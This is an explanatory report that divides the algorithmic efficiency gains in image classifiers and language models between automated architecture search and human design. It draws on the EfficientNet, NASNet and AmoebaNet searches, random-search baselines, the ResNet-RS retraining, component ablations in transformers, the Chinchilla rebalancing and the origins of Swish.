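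Tan, Chen and colleagues kept NASNet's program for proposing networks but changed the reward and the search space. With only the reward changed, the search found a network that scored 72.0% and ran in 100 milliseconds. With both changed, it found one that scored 75.2% and ran in 78 milliseconds. People built the new space from options close to MobileNetV2, so they deserve some credit for the 1.8x, even though the program picked the final arrangement.

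### Problems with the last step

EfficientNet-B0 used 2.8 times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2 but took the record because it needed 4 epochs instead of 20. At seven epochs the two would have been about level. Epochs are counted in whole numbers, and with so few of them, one more or less changes the result noticeably. Five epochs would make the gain 1.4x and the share about 10%, and three would make the gain 2.4x and the share about 21%.

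Tan and Le supplied that epoch count from their own training runs, including one they ran for this purpose with a warm-up (the period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually) of one epoch instead of five, whereas Hernandez and Brown trained the other networks with PyTorch's settings. Each of those networks needed at least seven epochs.

The standard settings also worked poorly for some human designs. Hernandez and Brown's MobileNetV2 reached 68.5%, against the 72.0% its designers had reported. Their ShuffleNet reached 64.6% against a reported 67.6%, and a wider version of ShuffleNet v2 reached 69.3% against 71.6%. Hernandez and Brown did not train ShuffleNet v2 with the EfficientNet recipe, or EfficientNet-B0 with their standard settings. If a better recipe had cut ShuffleNet v2's training from 20 epochs to 10, its total would have been 5.4 and it would have kept the record. That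 is quite possible, since smoothing the learning rate alone often gave a 2x to 4x gain. Later researchers retrained human designs with newer recipes to test such comparisons.

The target may also have favoured EfficientNet-B0 because of how the search scored candidates. Hernandez and Brown point out that researchers usually tune networks for final accuracy, not fast early learning, but the search in *MnasNet* scored candidates after five epochs. Tan and Le's paper does not specify whether they kept that shortened test. If they did, their search was selecting networks that learn quickly at the start, which is an advantage when the target takes four epochs to reach.

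AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the rest. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped at epoch 62, the total gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. The share from automated search would then rise from 15.5% to 17%, or from 32% to 36% when measured from MobileNetV2. The uncertainty in the last step matters much more than the uncertainty in the total.

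The 44x also omits the cost of the search, which in *MnasNet*'s case included training about 8,000 trial networks.

### What the human-designed parts contributed

Besides architecture search, Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections and appropriate scaling. They ran some ablations but relied mainly on indirect evidence, including what the original researchers credited. They caution that researchers have an incentive to emphasize what is new in their work.

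For batch normalization they cite a 14x reduction in the operations needed to train a network to the accuracy of Inception, the design family that began with GoogLeNet. Batch normalization rescales the inputs to each activation function using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, tested it on an Inception variant that took 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization and changing nothing else cut this to 13.3 million steps, a gain of 2.3x. The 14x came from a version that needed 2.1 million steps, but that version also raised the learning rate fivefold, removed dropout (a method that switches off random parts of the network during training) and made several smaller changes.

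On a log scale, 14x would be about 70% of the 44x, and 2.3x would be about 22%. A good argument for the larger figure is that normalization made the faster learning rate possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the rate fivefold in the original network, without normalization, its parameters grew without limit and training failed. But all the steps in the record after GoogLeNet, the last record holder without batch normalization, multiply to about 10x, which is less than 14x. Inception's accuracy was a harder target than AlexNet's, which may explain the difference.

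Hernandez and Brown also tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization and could not get it to learn at all. They suspect it would have needed carefully chosen starting values for its parameters. Taken literally, this result would credit batch normalization with the entire gain, an extreme case of the exaggeration that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

Sparsity means leaving out most of the possible connections between layers. GoogLeNet's designers described it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers gave much of the credit to sparser filters. Hernandez and Brown suggest crediting sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3x gain, which leaves 5.8x of ShuffleNet v2's 25x for normalization and residual connections together. Including the last step, to EfficientNet-B0, the split is about 39% for sparsity, 46% for normalization and residual connections, and 15% for search.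 Hernandez and Brown measured no separate gain for residual connections, which both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet-B0 contain.

This division credits nothing to scaling, yet scaling is the only part that Hernandez and Brown measured by direct experiment. They shrank ResNet-50 by two steps of the EfficientNet rule, cutting the depth by a factor of 1.4, the width by 1.2 and the resolution by 1.3. The smaller network matched AlexNet with 2.1 times less computation. Resizing a human-designed network from 2015 therefore gained more than the searched step, which gained 1.8x. Tan and Le had tuned the constants that set the proportions, so a little of this gain also belongs to search in its weakest sense. The ShuffleNet v2 results show the same effect on a smaller scale, since the standard version needed 1.4 times less computation than one with 1.5 times the width.

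### The gain at a harder target

Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9% and reported that EfficientNet-B1, the base network enlarged by one step of the scaling rule, needed 10 times less computation. Its designers reported that it reached this accuracy in 71 epochs.

OpenAI's figure of a 10x reduction in training compute from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-B1 is probably somewhat high. The same post lists totals of 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-B1, which would make the gain 23x, but the 0.75 appears to omit the factor of three for training that the other image entries include. Including it raises EfficientNet-B1's total to about 2.2 teraflop/s-days and lowers the gain to a little under 8x. Most of that gain comes from fewer operations per image, 0.70 billion compared with about 4 billion for ResNet-50. At AlexNet's accuracy,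 by contrast, EfficientNet-B0's advantage over ShuffleNet v2 came entirely from needing fewer epochs.

Hernandez and Brown were somewhat reassured that efficiency doubled at a similar rate for both accuracy targets, every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at the second. Two targets are not many, given how sharply the halving time varied with the target in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Still, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's summary of that study, notes that the 16-month figure falls within the study's range.

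The gain at ResNet-50's accuracy cannot be split into searched and human shares in the same way, because Hernandez and Brown give no figures for the human designs between the two networks. Published operation counts suggest that people had already found most of the saving per image. The double-width ShuffleNet v2 was 0.6 points less accurate than ResNet-50 but used about one-seventh of the operations. EfficientNet-B0 then cut the operations by another third and was 1.7 points more accurate than that ShuffleNet, a gain that includes the effect of its better training recipe.

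OpenAI invited other researchers to extend the record in its public list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020). The list last changed in June 2020, according to a January 2025 copy of its details.

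## Retests of searched image networks against retrained human designs

EfficientNet-B0 and ShuffleNet v2 were trained with different recipes, so an unknown part of EfficientNet-B0's 1.8x gain comes from the recipe. Researchers have since run stricter tests of searched image networks. Some compared the searched network with one picked at random from the same search space and trained the same way, which isolates what the search program added to the work of the people who built the space. Others retrained an older human design with the searched network's recipe.

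### The NASNet and AmoebaNet cells

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) introduced NASNet and the search space that many later studies reused. Searching on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so the researchers ran their search program on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They then stacked copies of the best cells into a larger network for ImageNet.

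The program designed two cells, a normal cell that keeps the height and width of the image maps and a reduction cell that halves them. Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the program chose two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 available operations, mostly filters of various shapes, because they were common in published networks. A recurrent network proposed 20,000 designs. The researchers trained each one for 20 epochs, then trained the best 250 in full.

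The largest NASNet matched SENet on ImageNet and beat DPN-131, the best published human design in the comparison, by 82.7% to 81.5% accuracy while using about a quarter fewer operations. At sizes suitable for phones, NASNet reached 74.0% and ShuffleNet 70.9% with a similar number of operations, but ShuffleNet v2 closed that gap within a year.

The paper's CIFAR-10 results show how much comparisons between searched and human-designed networks depend on the training recipe. A large NASNet had an error rate of 2.97%, slightly worse than the 2.86% of Shake-Shake, a human design of similar size. With cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, NASNet did better, with 2.40% against Shake-Shake's 2.56%. Cutout lowered the error by 0.3 to 0.6 points, while the gap between the two designs was at most 0.16 points.

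AmoebaNet came from an evolutionary search of the same space. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle the program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, usually changed one connection or operation in the copy, and trained it. It then discarded the oldest network in the population instead of the worst, so a design that had scored well by luck could not survive long unless its descendants also trained well.

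At NASNet's size, AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy with 23.1 billion operations. Real and colleagues then enlarged it by hand until they ran out of memory. The enlarged network reached 83.9%, a record at the time, with 104 billion operations. The extra 1.1 points took 4.5 times as many operations. Real and colleagues described AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. Their comparison left out SENet because its designers had tested it on a different version of ImageNet.

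People also edited the networks that the search found. Real and colleagues produced AmoebaNet-D by manually extrapolating from the evolutionary process and then optimizing the result for training speed. This variant won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

### What the searches cost

One AmoebaNet search used 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. NASNet's used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, although a footnote in the NASNet paper gives the total as 2,000 GPU-hours. *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a search method that uses less compute, lists NASNet at 1,800 GPU-days, which is consistent with four days on the pool of 450 GPUs mentioned in NASNet's appendix. The GPU-day totals for AmoebaNet and NASNet are not directly comparable because NASNet's search ran on a newer, faster type of GPU.

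The published compute figures also cover only a single run. Real and colleagues ran the evolutionary search five times and took the network with the highest validation accuracy as AmoebaNet-A, so finding it took closer to 15,750 GPU-days, not counting any tuning of the search.

A search is a one-time cost that later users share. If a training run with the old design costs T, the new design is g times as efficient, the search cost S, and people use the result n times, then:

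net gain = T / (T/g + S/n)

Suppose training the human design takes 10 GPU-days (T), the searched network reduces that by a factor of 1.8 (g), and the search takes 3,150 GPU-days (S). Over 100 later training runs, the net gain is 0.27x, because the search used far more compute than it saved. The search breaks even after about 709 runs, and after 10,000 the net gain is 1.7x. If each training run of the human design takes 1,000 GPU-days, the search breaks even by the eighth run. Search compute therefore matters a great deal for a network that few people train but little for a widely used one. The same accounting would also count the failed experiments behind human designs, which nobody has totalled.

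Weight sharing greatly reduced the compute needed for searches. DARTS, a popular method from 2018, needed about 5 GPU-days. It blends all the candidate operations and adjusts how much each one counts while the network trains. With that little compute, the search in the example would save as much as it used by the second run. Most of the tests against random networks cover these less compute-intensive searches.

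### Random networks from the same search space

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two random baselines. Random sampling draws a single network from the space, while random search draws many and keeps the best. Random search is much harder to beat. According to White and colleagues, a random search that evaluates k networks will, on average, find one in the top 100/k percent of the space, so 20,000 draws should reach the top 0.005%.

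Both expensive searches beat random search in their designers' own tests. After 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the best network Zoph and colleagues found with reinforcement learning was over 1 percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. But they noted that the gap was smaller than in the earlier search by Zoph and Le, and they took this as a sign that their new search space was well constructed. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run, and random search did worst.

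Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared random search with DARTS in DARTS's search space. They trained a set of shared parameters on randomly chosen networks, used those parameters to score thousands more, and retrained the most promising ones from scratch. With about 10 GPU-days of search each, random search found a network with an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.78% for their rerun of DARTS. The original DARTS paper had reported an error of 3.29% for random search, using a baseline that considered only 24 networks.

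Li and Talwalkar's random search also needed human tuning. With DARTS's settings, the networks it picked averaged 3.45% error, and adjusting the settings lowered this to about 3.0%. Results also varied from run to run, and the average over six runs of the whole procedure was 2.92%. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences since 2018 and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

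Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used the weaker baseline of random sampling. They ran four search methods ten times each on CIFAR-10, then trained the winners and ten randomly sampled networks identically. The random networks averaged 96.48% accuracy. The best method, NAO, averaged 96.86%, and the worst, BayesNAS, averaged 95.99%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods perform similarly to random sampling. This fairly describes the size of the differences, although their statistical tests did distinguish NAO and another method, ENAS, from random sampling.

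They attribute much of the problem to weight sharing. In a smaller search space where the true accuracy of every network was known, the ranking produced with shared parameters had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they trained the candidates separately, search beat random sampling by a significant margin. The original NASNet and AmoebaNet searches trained every candidate separately, so the poor results of the cheaper methods are not direct evidence against those two searches.

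### How much comes from the recipe and the space

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight random networks and eight searched ones with the method's own recipe, then compared the searched networks' accuracy with the random average. The searched networks were worse in 13 of the 40 cases. The largest relative gain was 2.87%, on CIFAR-100, but the same method gained only 0.43% on CIFAR-10. They included only methods that could search in less than four GPU-days, which excluded the NASNet and AmoebaNet searches.

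"NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" also trained the same eight random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with a plain recipe, a full set of modern training methods, and combinations in between. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the plain and full recipes, while the best gain from search on the same dataset was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

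Networks in the DARTS space differ little in accuracy, which left the search program little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even replacing the operations with a deliberately inefficient set, including plain filters 11 pixels wide, lowered the accuracy of random networks by only 0.18 points. They attribute these results to the hand-designed structure of the cell. Retraining the same network with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change much of the ranking.

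These results suggest that the search program deserves less credit, and the people who built the search space and training recipe more, but they do not give a compute-equivalent gain. None of the three groups measured how much extra training or network size the random designs would have needed to match the searched ones. A small accuracy gain can still be valuable. At a 3% error rate, a gain of 0.69 points removes more than a fifth of the errors.

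Random search does worse in some spaces. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NAS-Bench-101, whose networks all have known accuracies. When 2,000 random networks were trained, the one with the best validation score reached 93.66% accuracy on average, compared with 94.18% for the best network in the space. By the rule above, the best of 2,000 draws should rank in the top 0.05%, so part of this gap probably comes from noise in the validation scores. White and colleagues also cite studies in which random search did poorly on large, diverse spaces.

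The question remains open for newer systems. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still says that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, where a language model writes the search space, random search and evolution each won on three of six tasks. The paper suggests that the space contains many strong candidates. If so, most of the credit belongs to the design of the space rather than the search algorithm.

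### ResNets with EfficientNet's recipe

A random baseline cannot show whether people would have done as well without a purpose-built search space. To address this, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) updated ResNet, the 2015 human design, and compared it with EfficientNet in *Revisiting ResNets*. Two of them, Zoph and Shlens, had also worked on NASNet.

"Revisiting ResNets" began with ResNet-200, a 200-layer version that scored 79.0% on ImageNet after the standard 90 epochs of training. Its new training recipe closely followed EfficientNet's: 350 epochs with a smoothly falling learning rate, random image distortions, and several regularization methods, which keep a network from memorizing its training images. The recipe raised accuracy to 82.2% with no change to the architecture. Two human-designed architectural changes, squeeze-and-excitation and a set of small adjustments called ResNet-D,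 then raised it to 83.4%. The recipe therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the 4.4-point gain.

The gain attributed to each of these changes depended on the order in which Bello and colleagues added them. Training for 350 epochs lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when they added it early, because the network overfitted, and helped only with more regularization. Dropout also lowered accuracy until they reduced weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Reducing weight decay then raised accuracy by 1.5 points, the largest gain from any single step.

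Some of the recipe's 3.2-point gain comes from extra computation, since training for 350 epochs instead of 90 takes 3.9 times as much. This affects any comparison between EfficientNet and ResNets trained for 90 epochs, because the searched network had both longer training and a newer design.

Bello and colleagues next changed the size of the ResNets. They trained many combinations of depth, width and image resolution in full, and found that it is better to add layers than channels when overfitting is a risk, and to raise the resolution slowly. They called the resulting family ResNet-RS. The table compares its two largest members with EfficientNets of similar accuracy on a TPU, a chip Google designed for neural networks, and a V100 GPU.

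| Network | Accuracy | Operations per image | Time per TPU training step | GPU time | TPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-RS-350 | 84.0% | 69 billion | 1.1 s | 4.7 s | 7.3 GB |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.0% | 38 billion | 3.0 s | 15.7 s | 16.6 GB |
| ResNet-RS-420 | 84.4% | 128 billion | 2.1 s | 10.2 s | 15.5 GB |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7% | 74 billion | 6.0 s | 29.9 s | 28.3 GB |

These operation counts appear to include multiplications and additions separately, so they are about twice as high as the counts for NASNet and AmoebaNet. This does not change the ratios between rows.

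EfficientNet kept part of its advantage in operations. EfficientNet-B6 and the retrained ResNet both trained for 350 epochs, so at 84.0% accuracy B6's compute-equivalent gain is about 1.8x. That gain reflects both the searched base network and the scaling rule, which people wrote. Bello and colleagues estimate that B6 would have gained another 0.1 to 0.3 points with the newer image distortions, which would increase its advantage. However, they chose the ResNets' sizes for speed, so a ResNet sized to save operations might have come closer.

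The result is reversed when measured in time. ResNet-RS-350 trained 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNet-B6 on TPUs and 3.3 times as fast on GPUs. Across the family, ResNet-RS was 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs for similar accuracy.

RegNet, a 2020 family of networks that researchers found by progressively narrowing a design space, has been tested less thoroughly. Bello and colleagues note that it showed large speedups over its baselines, but only in short training runs without regularization. Its best accuracy was 79.9%. They consider it unclear whether such gains survive longer training with a modern recipe.

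### Why operation counts and speed disagree

Based on the table, ResNet-RS-350 performed about five times as many operations per second as EfficientNet-B6 on TPUs, and six times as many on GPUs. The difference comes mainly from EfficientNet's inverted residual block. The block filters each channel separately, which reduces arithmetic, but it still has to move large feature maps in and out of memory, and the chip is often idle until the data arrives. A ResNet's ordinary filters do much more arithmetic per number loaded, which suits the matrix units in modern chips.

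Training has to store each layer's activations until the backward pass, so memory use depends more on their size than on the number of parameters. ResNet-RS-350 has 3.8 times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B6 but uses less than half the memory.

Some of EfficientNet's slowness comes from its human-designed scaling rule, which raises the image resolution to 528 pixels for B6 and 600 for B7, while the two ResNets use 256 and 320. Bello and colleagues found little benefit from going above 320. When they lowered the resolution of several EfficientNets without changing the depth or width, the networks became much faster for their accuracy, though ResNet-RS remained ahead. They suggest that the original rule went wrong because Tan and Le derived it from a small grid search around one base network.

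In their experiments, adding channels was the best way to enlarge a ResNet trained for 10 epochs, but adding layers was clearly better after 350 epochs. A search that ranks candidates after a few epochs, as MnasNet's did, could therefore choose the wrong network.

When algorithmic progress is measured as a fall in operations, EfficientNet therefore shows a gain that someone training on these chips would not have seen. On TPUs, B6 is only about 0.37x as fast as ResNet-RS-350. A search whose reward counts operations, like the one that found EfficientNet-B0, optimizes for operation count and may do badly on chip time.

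Bello and colleagues also trained ResNet-RS with an additional 130 million images, using labels predicted by a very large EfficientNet. It reached 86.2% accuracy, matching an EfficientNet-B5 trained on the same images, and ran 4.7 times as fast on TPUs. Because a searched network produced the labels, some of the human design's accuracy came from search.

### Searched image distortions

Data augmentation creates new training examples by distorting existing images, for example by shifting or shearing them or changing their colours. EfficientNet's training recipe uses AutoAugment, a set of distortions found by automated search, which Cubuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. A year later they published RandAugment, which applies a random sequence of distortions to each image. People still supply the list of distortions and set their overall strength, but no program learns which ones to combine.

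Replacing AutoAugment with the simpler RandAugment did not reduce accuracy when Bello and colleagues retrained EfficientNets. B0 to B4 showed no improvement, and the larger B5 and B7 did slightly better. They describe AutoAugment, the learned procedure, as slightly worse overall. This suggests that the searched distortions were not essential for EfficientNet-B0, which set the last record in the 44x series, although the comparison covered final accuracy after long training, not accuracy after the four epochs that the record required.

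AutoAugment's search may still deserve some credit for RandAugment if its results suggested the simpler method. But by 2021, the gain that only a search could provide was close to zero. RandAugment itself added only 0.4 points of accuracy in the ResNet-200 tests, compared with 1.3 points for label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of its answers.

### The case for search on phones

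The arguments against EfficientNet's block apply to TPUs and GPUs, and Bello and colleagues recommend ordinary filters specifically for those chips. They expect successful designs to come from developing networks and hardware together, particularly where resources are tight, as on phones. Searches for networks that run on phones can do some of this by measuring running time on the device, as MnasNet's search did.

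MnasNet's lead over MobileNetV2 is measured against MobileNetV2's published accuracy, so it has the same training-recipe problem as the other comparisons. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), which introduced TuNAS, a method of searching for networks that run on phones, uses a more demanding test. It compares the search's results with MobileNetV2, MnasNet and an earlier searched network, all of which lie within the search space. It also draws random networks whose estimated running time is within 1 millisecond of the target, so that a search cannot score higher simply by choosing slower networks. Training 15 to 30 of these takes about as much compute as one run of the search.

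White and colleagues cite TuNAS, among other studies, as evidence that random search does poorly in large, diverse spaces. TuNAS uses increasingly hard search spaces, from a small one built around filter sizes and layer counts to a much larger one modelled on MobileNetV3. The evidence that search beats random choice is therefore stronger for these larger spaces of phone networks than for the narrow CIFAR-10 cells, where nearly every network performs well.

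## Component tests in language models

Researchers can also estimate shares by replacing one part of a current model with its older counterpart and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models. They also trained families of models at several sizes, because they suspected that the largest gains grow with the compute budget. Of the parts they tested, only SwiGLU came even partly from automated search, which found the Swish function it uses.

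### One change at a time

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues trained each variant on web text with at least three learning rates and recorded the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. A transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOP.

| Change | Gain | Origin |
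|---|---|---|
| GELU activation to SwiGLU | 1.17x | A human-designed gate around a function that a search found |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44x | People |
| Normalization after each sublayer to normalization before it | 1.87x | People |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09x | People |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67x | People |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x | People |

Attention does not register word order, so a transformer needs a separate signal for position. The original design added a fixed pattern of waves to the numbers that represent each word. Rotary encoding instead rotates the numbers that attention compares, by an angle that depends on the word's position. Other researchers have estimated the gain from this change at 1.1x to 1.7x, and Gundlach and colleagues expect it to vary with the length of the text.

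The largest gain came from normalizing the numbers before each attention or feed-forward step instead of after it. RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the average, added little. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such changes also make training more stable, a benefit that compute savings don't measure.

AdamW is a variant of Adam, and the two performed almost identically. The 1.67x gain over SGD may be overstated, since another group found a much smaller gap after tuning SGD carefully. Gundlach and colleagues did not test Lion, the optimizer found by program search.

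### Four changes together

The gains in the first four rows multiply to about 3.4x, and the small gain from the schedule raises the prediction to 3.55x. Gundlach and colleagues tested this prediction by building a "Retro Transformer", which reverts the activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule all at once. The modern version was only 1.33x as efficient as the Retro Transformer.

That figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. A comparison of individual training curves gave 2.7x. Both results are well below 3.55x, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The shortfall fits Gundlach and colleagues' view that components are suited to one another.

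To divide the 1.33x among the components, Gundlach and colleagues shrink every gain in the same proportion on a log scale:

ln(1.33) / ln(3.55) ≈ 0.225

1.17^0.225 ≈ 1.036

SwiGLU's 1.17x therefore becomes about 1.04x. This adjustment uses one of several attribution rules and relies on the untested assumption that the overlap affects all components equally.

### The transformer's gain

Gundlach and colleagues also trained three families of models: modern transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each family they fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

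loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove. A larger α means that extra compute helps more. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the Retro Transformers and 0.093 for the modern transformers. Because the two transformer exponents are so close, Gundlach and colleagues treat the later components as scale-invariant. The LSTM exponent is well below both, so the LSTMs' disadvantage grows with the compute budget.

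The curves can be solved for the compute that an LSTM would need to match a Retro Transformer trained with compute C:

gain = (A_LSTM / A_retro)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on C is about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles the gain. The fitted values of A are 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the Retro Transformer. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the formula gives a gain of about 1,400x. They report 1,309x, and rounding in the exponents could explain the difference.

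The transformer's gain also depends on which model has the fixed budget. If the LSTM is trained on 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is about 230x on the same curves. A transformer needs only a moderately sized run to match a large LSTM, whereas matching a large transformer with an LSTM takes enormous extra compute.

Estimates at smaller compute budgets are much closer together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at about 77x for 2017 compute budgets. They quote 20x to 50x from Sanderson and colleagues (2025) for runs of around 10^19 FLOP, and 60x from Ho and colleagues, although Ho and colleagues used about 7x to calculate the transformer's log share. Hernandez and Brown found 61x for English-to-French translation, comparing the transformer with an LSTM-based system from three years earlier. These estimates cover different tasks, so their agreement is only rough support for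 any one of them.

The LSTM curve is less certain than the transformer curves. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They checked that one LSTM layer did better than two and that leaving out dropout helped, but they concede that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap.

### The Chinchilla rebalancing

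A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in their Chinchilla work that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 recommendation to small test models, a miscount of parameters and a fixed-length warm-up period.

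Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They took the Chinchilla law as the truth and asked what loss a developer following the Kaplan rule would reach. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their formulas imply:

Kaplan rule: about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens

Chinchilla rule: about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens

A model balanced by the Chinchilla rule could match the first of these with 3.7 times less compute. The gain depends on scale because the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules converge within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge beyond it. For most current compute budgets, the gain is below 10x.

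The 3.7x figure also depends on developers having followed the Kaplan rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards. For many models, nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developers used. It is also unclear whether fitting a rule to many training runs counts as search.

### The 3,360x reconstruction

Combining these results gives an estimate of the total gain over an LSTM at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues split the 1,309x into 352x for moving from the LSTM to a transformer balanced by the Kaplan rule and 3.7x for the rebalancing. The remaining 2.6x comes from the four later components, which give 1.33x, and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks and give about 2x. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2x from published comparisons, which disagree, rather than from their own experiments.

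| Step | Gain | Log share of 3,360x |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |

People designed the transformer and mixture-of-experts layers, so by this accounting any searched component can make up at most a small part of the last row.

The total is an extrapolation from runs of roughly 10^17 FLOP to a budget about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much it depends on the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's. When they changed that difference by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponent without keeping that loss fixed, the total ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the fit within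 the measured range. In both tests, the LSTM-to-transformer step and the rebalancing made up most of the total.

The 3,360x total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x from Ho and colleagues' trend. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), a long tail of smaller innovations, or errors in their own exponents could explain the gap. Search may have produced some of these smaller innovations. If it had produced the entire 6.5x, it would account for about 19% of the 22,000x on a log scale, but it probably contributed less because there are so many other explanations.

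### Where Swish came from

The activation function in SwiGLU has a more complicated history than its reputation as a product of search suggests. Until 2017 the standard activation function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) tried to replace it with a function found by a program.

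"Searching for Activation Functions" built candidate activation functions from a repeated unit that applies a simple function to each of two inputs and combines the results with a third function. People supplied the lists of functions, such as squares, square roots, sines and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a candidate had only one unit, the program could try every combination. With several units there were around 10^12 possibilities, so a recurrent network proposed candidates, as in Zoph and Le's search. Each candidate replaced ReLU in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps.

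Simple candidates did better than complicated ones. Ramachandran and colleagues put the best new functions into three larger networks, and two functions matched or beat ReLU in all of them. They chose one of the two and named it Swish:

Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(βx)

In Swish, β is either fixed or learned by the network. With β at 0 the function is a straight line, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. Swish needs only one unit, and people had already included the sigmoid of one input multiplied by the other in the list of combining functions. The search therefore only had to find the right inputs for that function.

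Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in a NASNet built for phones and by 0.6 points in Inception-ResNet-v2. Ramachandran and colleagues compared these gains with the 1.3 points that a year of redesigning and enlarging the Inception family had produced. Swish outperformed ReLU in all nine models tested and GELU in eight of them.

Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed Swish with β fixed at 1 for reinforcement learning, under the name SiL, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel designed in 2016, has a very similar shape, close to Swish with β at 1.4. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, credits the β = 1 version to Elfwing and colleagues but still calls Swish the first activation function to originate from an automated search. Both statements are defensible, because the search found the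 function independently and covered a whole family of curves. But SwiGLU, as language models first used it, fixes β at 1, the version published before the search.

### What the gate contributes

A transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which expands each word's list of numbers, applies an activation and shrinks the list again. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first half of that block with a gated one:

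ordinary block: Swish(xW) × W₂

SwiGLU block: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) × W₂

W, V and W₂ are tables of parameters, and ⊗ multiplies two lists number by number, so one copy of the input controls how much of the other passes through. Because the gated block needs a third table, Shazeer reduced the middle layer's width by one third, which kept the number of parameters and operations the same.

Gating is an old human idea. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces it to the LSTM, and Shazeer adapted the form from a 2016 paper by Dauphin and colleagues. He tried several activations in the gate and one variant without an activation. He did not explain the results, which he attributed to "divine benevolence".

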